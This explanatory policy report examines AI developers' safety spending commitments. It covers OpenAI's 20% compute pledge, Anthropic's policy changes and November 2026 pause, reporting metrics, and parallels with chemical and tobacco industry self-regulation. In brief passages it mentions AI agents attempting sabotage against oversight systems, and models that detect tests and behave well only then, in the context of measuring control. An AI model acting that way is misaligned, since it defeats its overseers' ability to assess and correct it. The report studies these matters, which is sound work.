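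Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for compute distribution and some other metrics, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Publishing only totals would protect companies' confidential information, but it would also hide which companies neglect safety. If four developers of equal size had safety shares of 10%, 10%, 2% and 2%, the public would see only the 6% average. It would be better to publish a single annual safety share for each company and keep the breakdown confidential.

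Reporting costs should not be a serious obstacle for frontier developers. If logging and auditing cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of what Anthropic earned in six months. The same amount would be half the revenue of a company with $20 million in sales, so the reporting requirement should apply only above a threshold such as the $500 million in SB 53. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say any measure should have a low cost or a clear benefit even if automated AI research proves less dangerous than some people fear. An annual report would probably meet that standard, because investors and customers could use it either way.

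Fist and colleagues also want this information so that, if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough, governments can give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Governments could not do that fairly without knowing how companies already use their resources, and they would have little time to build an accounting system during an emergency. Fist and colleagues want governments to act in advance in seven areas, including transparency and better verification technology.

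A more serious objection is that companies can relabel ordinary work as safety research. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own definition, but relabeled work would pass the audit if that definition were broad enough. Regulators could reduce the problem by writing the definition themselves. Whistleblower protection would also help, since the engineers on a project usually know what it is for. Companies would still do some gaming, as they do in their ordinary accounts.

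The last objection is that these reports draw attention to spending, when what matters is whether AI systems are safe. A developer could spend a third of its budget on safety research that achieved nothing and get better publicity than one that solved an important problem cheaply. Managers might also keep a weak project going because closing it would lower the share of the budget spent on safety.

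Some of the metrics from Chan and colleagues measure results. These include the percentage of an AI agent's deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight systems catch in a controlled test, the share of AI-written code and analysis that turns out to have defects, and the number of real incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the company's research. A safety report should include such figures where they exist.

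Measures of results are not reliable enough to replace measures of spending, though. The number of recorded incidents can rise because a company has become better at finding them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors that its ability to assess a model's safety has a "significant limitation", because the model may detect that it is being tested. Chan and colleagues make the same point about misalignment tests in general. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its scores could improve while it became more dangerous. Audited spending figures don't depend on how a model behaves in tests, so they are worth reporting alongside results.

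### A specimen report

A one-page annual report would be enough for most readers. The example below uses the invented developer from the discussion of money, compute and staff, which spends $6 billion on R&D. The report gives the change in both safety spending and the safety share, because a company that could choose between them would probably publish only the more flattering one.

The report excludes dual-purpose work and the cost of running safeguards from the safety total. It lists grants to outside researchers separately to avoid double counting.

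| Item | Entry for the year to December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amount | $450 million on safety research: $300 million of compute and $150 million of staff costs |
| Denominator | $6 billion of AI R&D spending: $5 billion of compute and $1 billion of staff costs. This excludes the cost of serving customers. |
| Safety share | 7.5% of R&D money, 6% of R&D compute and 15% of researchers |
| Period | The full year. The safety share of R&D compute ranged from 4% to 9% in individual months. |
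| Definition | Alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and research on preventing misuse. The definition has not changed since last year. |
| Dual-purpose work | $600 million, or 10% of R&D money, not included in the safety amount |
| Running safeguards | $200 million, not included in R&D |
| Grants to outside researchers | $20 million, not included in R&D |
| Change since last year | Safety spending rose from $268 million to $450 million. R&D spending doubled from $3 billion, so the safety share of R&D money fell from 8.9% to 7.5%. |
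| Unmet requests | Safety teams received 80% of the compute they requested. The company delayed three safety projects for lack of chips. |
| Results | Oversight systems caught 88 of 100 sabotage attempts in a controlled test, compared with 81 of 100 last year. |
| Auditor | An independent firm that does no other work for the company. It compared the compute logs with cloud invoices and reviewed 400 jobs chosen at random. |
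| Auditor's finding | The true safety share of R&D money is probably between 7% and 8%. The auditor could not classify jobs worth $20 million, and the company left them out of the safety amount. |

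## Have AI companies kept their commitments to safety research?

AI companies have kept some of their safety commitments and weakened or missed others, and many of the promises are too vague for outsiders to tell whether they were kept. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute. The team set up to do the work apparently got far less, though OpenAI may still be able to meet the pledge's literal terms. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development, then voluntarily delayed a training run that November.

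### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members.

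In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so the promised amount would not grow with the company. The pledge did not specify how much the research would get each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

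These readings are far apart, and OpenAI's growth has widened the gap. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The table uses the 2023 figure as a rough stand-in for the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The real figure could be higher, since "secured" might include chips OpenAI had ordered but not received.

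| Reading of the pledge | Share of 2023 capacity | Share of 2024 capacity | Share of 2025 capacity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| A twentieth of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1–2% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% | 0.1–0.2% |

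The first reading is the one a casual reader would take away, but it contradicts the wording.

The announcement, the closure of the team and Leike's complaint are all public. Leike wrote on X after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The evidence on how much compute the team received is weaker. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn did not name them because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

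Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. It is unclear whether that is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had by 2024. If it is a share of the 2024 amount, it is well below the 6.7% required under the second reading but about equal to the 1.7% required under the third.

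After a group of US senators asked whether it would honor the pledge, OpenAI replied in the summer of 2024 that it continued to uphold the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". The original announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also loosened the terms in its reply. It had promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment" over four years, and now described it as compute for "AI safety", a much wider category, over "a multi-year period". It did not say how much compute it had used so far.

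The evidence is fairly strong that the Superalignment team got much less compute than the public had reason to expect. The sources agreed on this, Leike complained publicly, and OpenAI gave no figure to contradict them. Nobody outside the company can say whether OpenAI broke the literal pledge, which runs until July 2027. On the weakest reading, OpenAI promised a total of one fifth of a year's compute at the 2023 level over the four years. That is about 2% of its capacity in 2025 alone, and the company may already have provided it.

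### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The promise covered conduct rather than spending, but it could have forced the company to spend more on safety, because a pause would last until the safeguards were ready.

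A rewritten policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, omitted that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would lead the field, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also wrote that tests often can't establish whether a model has become dangerous enough to trigger a safeguard, and that a single company probably can't achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against a hostile state.

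The argument about competition is serious, and Jones's description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma supports it. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed its promise as the potential harm was growing. Anthropic did at least make the change public, which made it easier to judge than OpenAI's pledge.

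The new policy relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the deadline as January 1, 2027 and the test as a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic reported that it met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

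An outsider can understand this goal and see when it is due, but Anthropic wrote the test, ran it and graded the result. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal, so it did not pick a target it was certain to meet.

Anthropic continued to show restraint after dropping the promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is highly critical of the company, cites an October post in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result.

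### How researchers have scored companies

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model) and prioritizing research on the risks AI poses to society. None specified how much the companies would spend on that research.

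*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The researchers broke each commitment into smaller criteria and searched for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

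Like the grades in the AI Safety Index, these scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. OpenAI ranked first even though it reportedly left its main alignment team short of chips, so a high score reveals little about resources. The rubric covered the White House commitments, which did not include the 20% pledge.

Companies made their next large set of promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and several more later, agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined which risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Their only promise about resources was to assign "sufficient" ones.

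SaferAI, a French nonprofit, found 12 safety frameworks and graded them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Its 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 52%.

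SaferAI graded the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and it applied a stricter standard than the companies had accepted. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the Seoul commitments were weak than that companies broke them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitment to be open about testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Both positions were possible because the companies had promised transparency without agreeing on a deadline for publishing test results.

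Anthropic's 2026 change of policy raises a similar question. The company signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a developer whose competitors keep going. Continuing because rivals are close behind is hard to reconcile with them, unless Anthropic would set its threshold for intolerable risk higher.

### The promises of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay about controlling the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own, which he hoped "to formalize over time". These steps are therefore current practice, and Anthropic could reverse them without breaking a formal policy.

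Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, he said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

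Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the run begin. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real, though not of its exact length, is Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic could face lawsuits if that statement were false. The disclosure also means that the decision was at least a month old when Amodei announced it.

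The delay may have little effect on how soon dangerous systems arrive, because Anthropic did not stop its other research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A short delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to make its weights much harder to steal, a benefit his estimate does not measure.

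For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), the wait is meant to prevent a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, and to give people more time to study the new model first. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

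Lifland is more positive about this measure. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all very uncertain.

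Anthropic decides when a model has finished training, whether it advances the frontier, and which research counts as capability work. Alignment, security and other safety research are exempt from the 14-day wait, but work that serves both safety and capabilities is hard to classify, as it is in any measure of safety spending. An auditor could use the compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose to find jobs the new model started during the 14 days and check their purpose.

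Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company is now moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders. That is a large number compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at the company in March.

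Anthropic did not say how many people worked on safety before, which makes its promise less informative. Some of the people moving will also do operational work. The company fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, for example, which is useful but is not alignment research. By early December it had published no breakdown of the new posts, and nobody outside the company could know how long people would stay in them.

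Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models while it improves its safety measures (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the easiest of the promises to check because general releases are public. The pause does not affect models already on sale, and Anthropic had released two new models on November 9.

In OpenAI's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed principles for the whole industry. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improve, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They set no threshold,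 date or amount of safety spending, so the essay is less specific than OpenAI's 2023 pledge or Altman's statement in August that the company had shifted compute to safety.

OpenAI did make one promise that outsiders can follow, to keep publishing its models' perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

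perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 50% would reduce the perplexity to 2.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's equivalent curve on December 4. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist had released the company's trend, going back to GPT-3.5, in November. OpenAI has therefore begun to keep its promise, and its main competitor responded within days. However, each company measured its own models, and perplexities are comparable only if the models predict the same text, split into tokens the same way. The measure also leaves out what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

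Amodei's promise in September to give embedded evaluators employee-like access is old enough to have produced results. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that "we will do the same". Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI signed its agreements with four organizations in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Thezvi) credits both companies for letting evaluators in but finds that neither has granted the full access it promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. The promise did not define "employee-like", so a company can reasonably claim to have kept it while giving evaluators less access than an ordinary engineer gets.

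### What makes a commitment checkable

None of the main promises had all five features that make a commitment easiest for outsiders to check: a number, the total or baseline it is measured against, a date, someone responsible, and a penalty for failure.

| Commitment | Number | Denominator or baseline | Date | Owner | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, in an unpublished amount | July 2027, with no yearly targets | Two team leaders, who left in 2024 | None |
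| Seoul commitments on resources | None | None | None | Each company | None |
| Anthropic's jailbreak-finding goal | At least equal to the bug bounty | All bounty participants' findings | January 1, 2027 | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | An unpublished start date | January 2027 | Anthropic | Possible lawsuits over the prospectus |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days | The end of training, as Anthropic defines it | Applies to each new frontier model | Anthropic | None |
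| Anthropic's staff moves | More than 100 people | Unpublished number of safety staff | None | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | None | Perplexity and other tests | None | None | None |

Even an outsider who knew exactly how many chip-hours OpenAI had spent on alignment could not have calculated whether the company was on track to meet its 20% commitment, because the total it was a percentage of was not known. The figure sounded more exact than a promise of "sufficient resources", but a percentage of an unknown total can give a false sense of precision.

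Intermediate deadlines matter because people leave and priorities change. A team that expects its compute in the fourth year will receive almost nothing if the company disbands the team in the first. A yearly minimum would have required OpenAI to admit a shortfall by July 2024, around the time the people who knew most about it were leaving.

Whoever is responsible for keeping a commitment also needs the authority to keep it. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He had no part in directing the team after November 2023. If the team had controlled its own allocation of chips, it would have depended less on one person's standing with the executives who rejected its requests.

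Penalties are the rarest feature of these commitments. California's SB 53 provides a weak one, because its fines also apply to large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. A company could make a spending pledge enforceable by writing it into that framework. But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in that policy does not automatically become a legal duty.

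A few more terms would have improved the 20% pledge. For example, a developer with 100 million chip-hours a year at the time of the promise could commit at least 20 million chip-hours to alignment research in each of the next four years, let the head of alignment assign them without further approval, and have an auditor publish the total every July. For each chip-hour it failed to provide, the developer would pay a fixed sum, say $3, into an independent research fund. If it provided only 5 million chip-hours in a year, it would owe $45 million.

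The price would have to be higher than what the chips are worth to the company's other teams. If an hour of chip time earned $4 in a product, the company would do better to pay the $3 and keep the chips. The fund would gain money, but the alignment team would still be short of compute.

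## Are safety spending commitments public relations?

Some safety spending commitments are probably public relations, but a company's motive matters less than what it would lose by breaking its word. In the 1990s the US chemical industry ran a voluntary safety program with no real penalties, and its members cut pollution no faster than companies that didn't join. US tobacco companies paid for decades of research that helped them deny the harm their products caused. Both cases support critics of voluntary AI commitments and suggest what would make such commitments easier to believe.

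### Four objections

Many critics call safety pledges cheap talk, meaning promises that companies can make or break without consequence. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

Hermle and Leicht argue that a developer needs billions of dollars to stay at the frontier, and that the investors and compute providers who supply the money will not tolerate a promise that reduces their returns. A company would then behave much like its competitors even if its founders were sincere.

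Events since 2024 mostly support them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the rule did not cover coding models. Companies have also reversed promises unrelated to research. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and then gradually reversed their positions.

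Other critics accept that companies spend the money but argue that it mainly improves their products. Ren and colleagues gave this view some support in 2024, when they found that scores on popular alignment benchmarks largely tracked general capability. If a developer reports $450 million of safety research but would have spent $300 million of it anyway to please customers, its pledge added at most $150 million.

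Other critics worry that paying for research buys influence over researchers. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made this case in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with that of tobacco companies. A company can gain this influence without bribing anyone. It can fund people whose questions suit it, and a researcher who wants a second grant has a reason to avoid questions that don't. AI developers have more influence than most funders because they also decide who may study their unreleased models.

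The last objection is that talk about safety helps large companies win rules that shut out rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economic argument behind this is sound, because a fixed compliance cost burdens a start-up far more than a frontier developer. A company with a large safety team also looks like the natural adviser to legislators.

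If OpenAI proved that it had spent every chip-hour of its 20% pledge, it would refute the objection that the pledge was empty. But it would also strengthen another objection, because it would have funded a great deal of research that it could steer.

### What Responsible Care changed

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created Responsible Care. The program required members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices.

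The codes told companies which practices to adopt but set no specific results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

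*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the study did not have to rely on what the companies said about themselves. The sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

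King and Lenox adjusted the comparison for differences in what the factories made. They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more.

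Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program began. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to gain from a better public image. After the program started, their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members.

The finding of slower improvement is less certain than it sounds. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the result pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant. That test could use only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the program did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

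The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production for most of the improvement, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A company could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining Responsible Care even if the program had contributed nothing. Similarly, AI developers with fast-growing budgets can advertise a rise in safety spending since making a commitment, even if the commitment didn't cause it.

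Later research found worse results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Because companies chose whether to join, a simple comparison could have mistaken existing differences between companies for the effect of membership. They dealt with this partly by using facts that predicted membership but should not have affected pollution directly, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

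King and Lenox suggested that a safety program could make things worse, because if every company adopts the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, and the bad ones face less pressure. Most frontier developers now publish a safety framework, and these frameworks could have the same effect.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI developers respond the same way, voluntary commitments will do more to stop thieves from copying their models than to protect bystanders.

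King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the chemical industry responded to the criticism by changing the program's leadership, bringing in outside inspectors and setting up a system for disciplining members. He thought the early results were encouraging.

Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, but the later evidence is disappointing. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small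 benefit.

The audits cover a company's management system, so an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste is increasing. The auditors themselves were probably not the weak point. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, uses independent firms, and a national accreditation body monitors them.

Gallagher sees the same danger in AI. The separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53 defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy.

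Responsible Care was a code of conduct rather than a spending pledge, and it is only one case. However, the chemical industry was easier to check than AI is now. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from AI, but none is comprehensive and compulsory like the record of toxic releases King and Lenox used. Researchers therefore could not repeat that study on AI developers.

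### What tobacco money bought

The tobacco industry's pledge is the closest precedent for a research commitment that was public relations. In January 1954, as evidence accumulated that smoking causes lung cancer, US cigarette companies bought advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to pay for it.

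*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives of tobacco companies to support science rather than shun it, because they could use it to sow doubt. The industry then funded scientists skeptical of the link between smoking and disease. By the 1970s it was secretly paying social scientists and others to stir up controversy about the benefits of smoking, as *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* describes.

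Much of the research was respectable. The committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent around $300 million over four decades, a large part of it on basic biology that did not address whether cigarettes make people ill. The ordinary grants let the industry say it was looking for answers. Company lawyers also chose "special projects" that might help in court.

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

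BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion. The 88 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. The percentages were 94% and 13%, a ratio of about seven. That gap is still very large, and it remained after Barnes and Bero allowed for the quality of the articles. Readers often could not have known about the industry ties, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who paid for them.

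The gap does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry looked for scientists who already had doubts. Its funding may mostly have changed whose work got written and noticed, which would have misled the public just as effectively. An AI developer could do the same without pressuring any researcher, for example by funding only people who think safety research can keep pace with rapid development.

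The companies also hid results. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had deceived the public for more than 50 years and had "suppressed research", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She found that they had distorted the truth about low-tar and light cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting. These cigarettes looked safer, which helped the companies sell an unsafe product. The government failed to prove some of its allegations, including that the companies had deliberately decided not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

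Tobacco companies used voluntary agreements in a similar way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large company in the UK, which showed that the industry knew such agreements did not work. The industry promoted them to avoid compulsory rules and gain access to governments. However, in 2009 Philip Morris, the US market leader, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority to regulate tobacco. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its advertising limits would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. A company may therefore oppose or welcome rules, depending on how they affect its market share.

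Cigarette companies paid for research to deny a danger, while frontier AI developers publish research showing that their own models can deceive people or break out of tests. The comparison with tobacco works better for how companies choose which questions to study and for results that are never published. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains that the tobacco industry's conduct came to light through whistleblowers and lawsuits. A 1998 legal settlement closed three of the industry's research bodies, 44 years after the advertisements.

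### When a promise reveals something

A promise is informative if an insincere company would not think it worth making. Economists call this costly signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, a degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people would find it too hard to finish.

Suppose two AI developers are each deciding whether to pledge $100 million a year for safety research that does nothing for their products. Public trust is worth $60 million a year to each of them, because it brings customers, recruits and lighter regulation. The insincere developer places no value on the research itself, while the sincere one values it at $110 million a year and would pay for it even if nobody noticed.

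If nobody can check the spending, the insincere developer makes the pledge, spends nothing and gains $60 million. The sincere one keeps its promise and gains $60 million + $110 million − $100 million = $70 million. Both make the same promise, so the public can't use it to tell which developer is sincere.

A penalty can change this. If a company that breaks its pledge has a 50% chance of paying $130 million, breaking it costs $65 million on average, more than the trust is worth. Keeping the pledge would also leave the insincere developer $40 million worse off, so it does better to promise nothing.

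| Situation | Sincere developer | Insincere developer | Does the pledge tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | Keeps the pledge, gains $70 million | Breaks the pledge, gains $60 million | No |
| A certain fine of $1 million | Keeps the pledge, gains $70 million | Breaks the pledge, gains $59 million | No |
| A 50% chance of a $130 million penalty | Keeps the pledge, gains $70 million | Makes no pledge | Yes |
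| The same penalty, but the research also improves products by $80 million | Keeps the pledge, gains $150 million | Keeps the pledge, gains $40 million | No |

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a spending pledge under that law would distinguish the two developers only if trust were worth less than that. The last row combines cheap talk with the objection about products. Work that pays for itself is a poor signal because an insincere company would do it too, although the public still gets the research.

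Requiring payment up front can also deter insincere pledges. If each developer had to pay the $100 million into an independent fund before advertising its pledge, the insincere one would stay out, without any inspector or penalty, because the trust it gained would be worth only $60 million. A payment of $7.5 million, the size of OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project, would be too small to deter it.

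Companies can earn some trust without publishing any spending figures. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Anthropic with "substantial investment in technical safety research" nine months before it disclosed what share of its compute went to safety. Anthropic's published papers gave them some basis for this, but they could not have known how much it spent on safety compared with its other research.

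Hermle and Leicht's argument shows a limit of the model, which assumes that a company is either sincere or not. If investors and competitors can make a sincere company insincere, a costly signal shows only whether the company was sincere when it paid. A pledge that lasts several years therefore needs a penalty that applies every year.

### How far the replies hold

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that a promise is harder to fake when it costs revenue. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run in November 2026 is better evidence of sincerity than an essay would be, because a late model usually means lost sales. But outsiders don't know how much the delay cost, and Anthropic has enough cash to afford gestures that would ruin a smaller company. Giving up revenue also proves little if a company expects to earn it back through trust or favorable rules.

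A public promise also gives critics and employees a standard to enforce. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, critics could point to promises the company had made in 2023. Google appeared to publish a longer report in late June 2025, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The criticism may have helped, but the report came months after the full version of the model was released, when people were already using the model.

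Employees can hold a company to a promise only if they are free to speak. Kahn reports that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticized it or mentioned that the clause existed. Sam Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, the people who knew most about the 20% pledge had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

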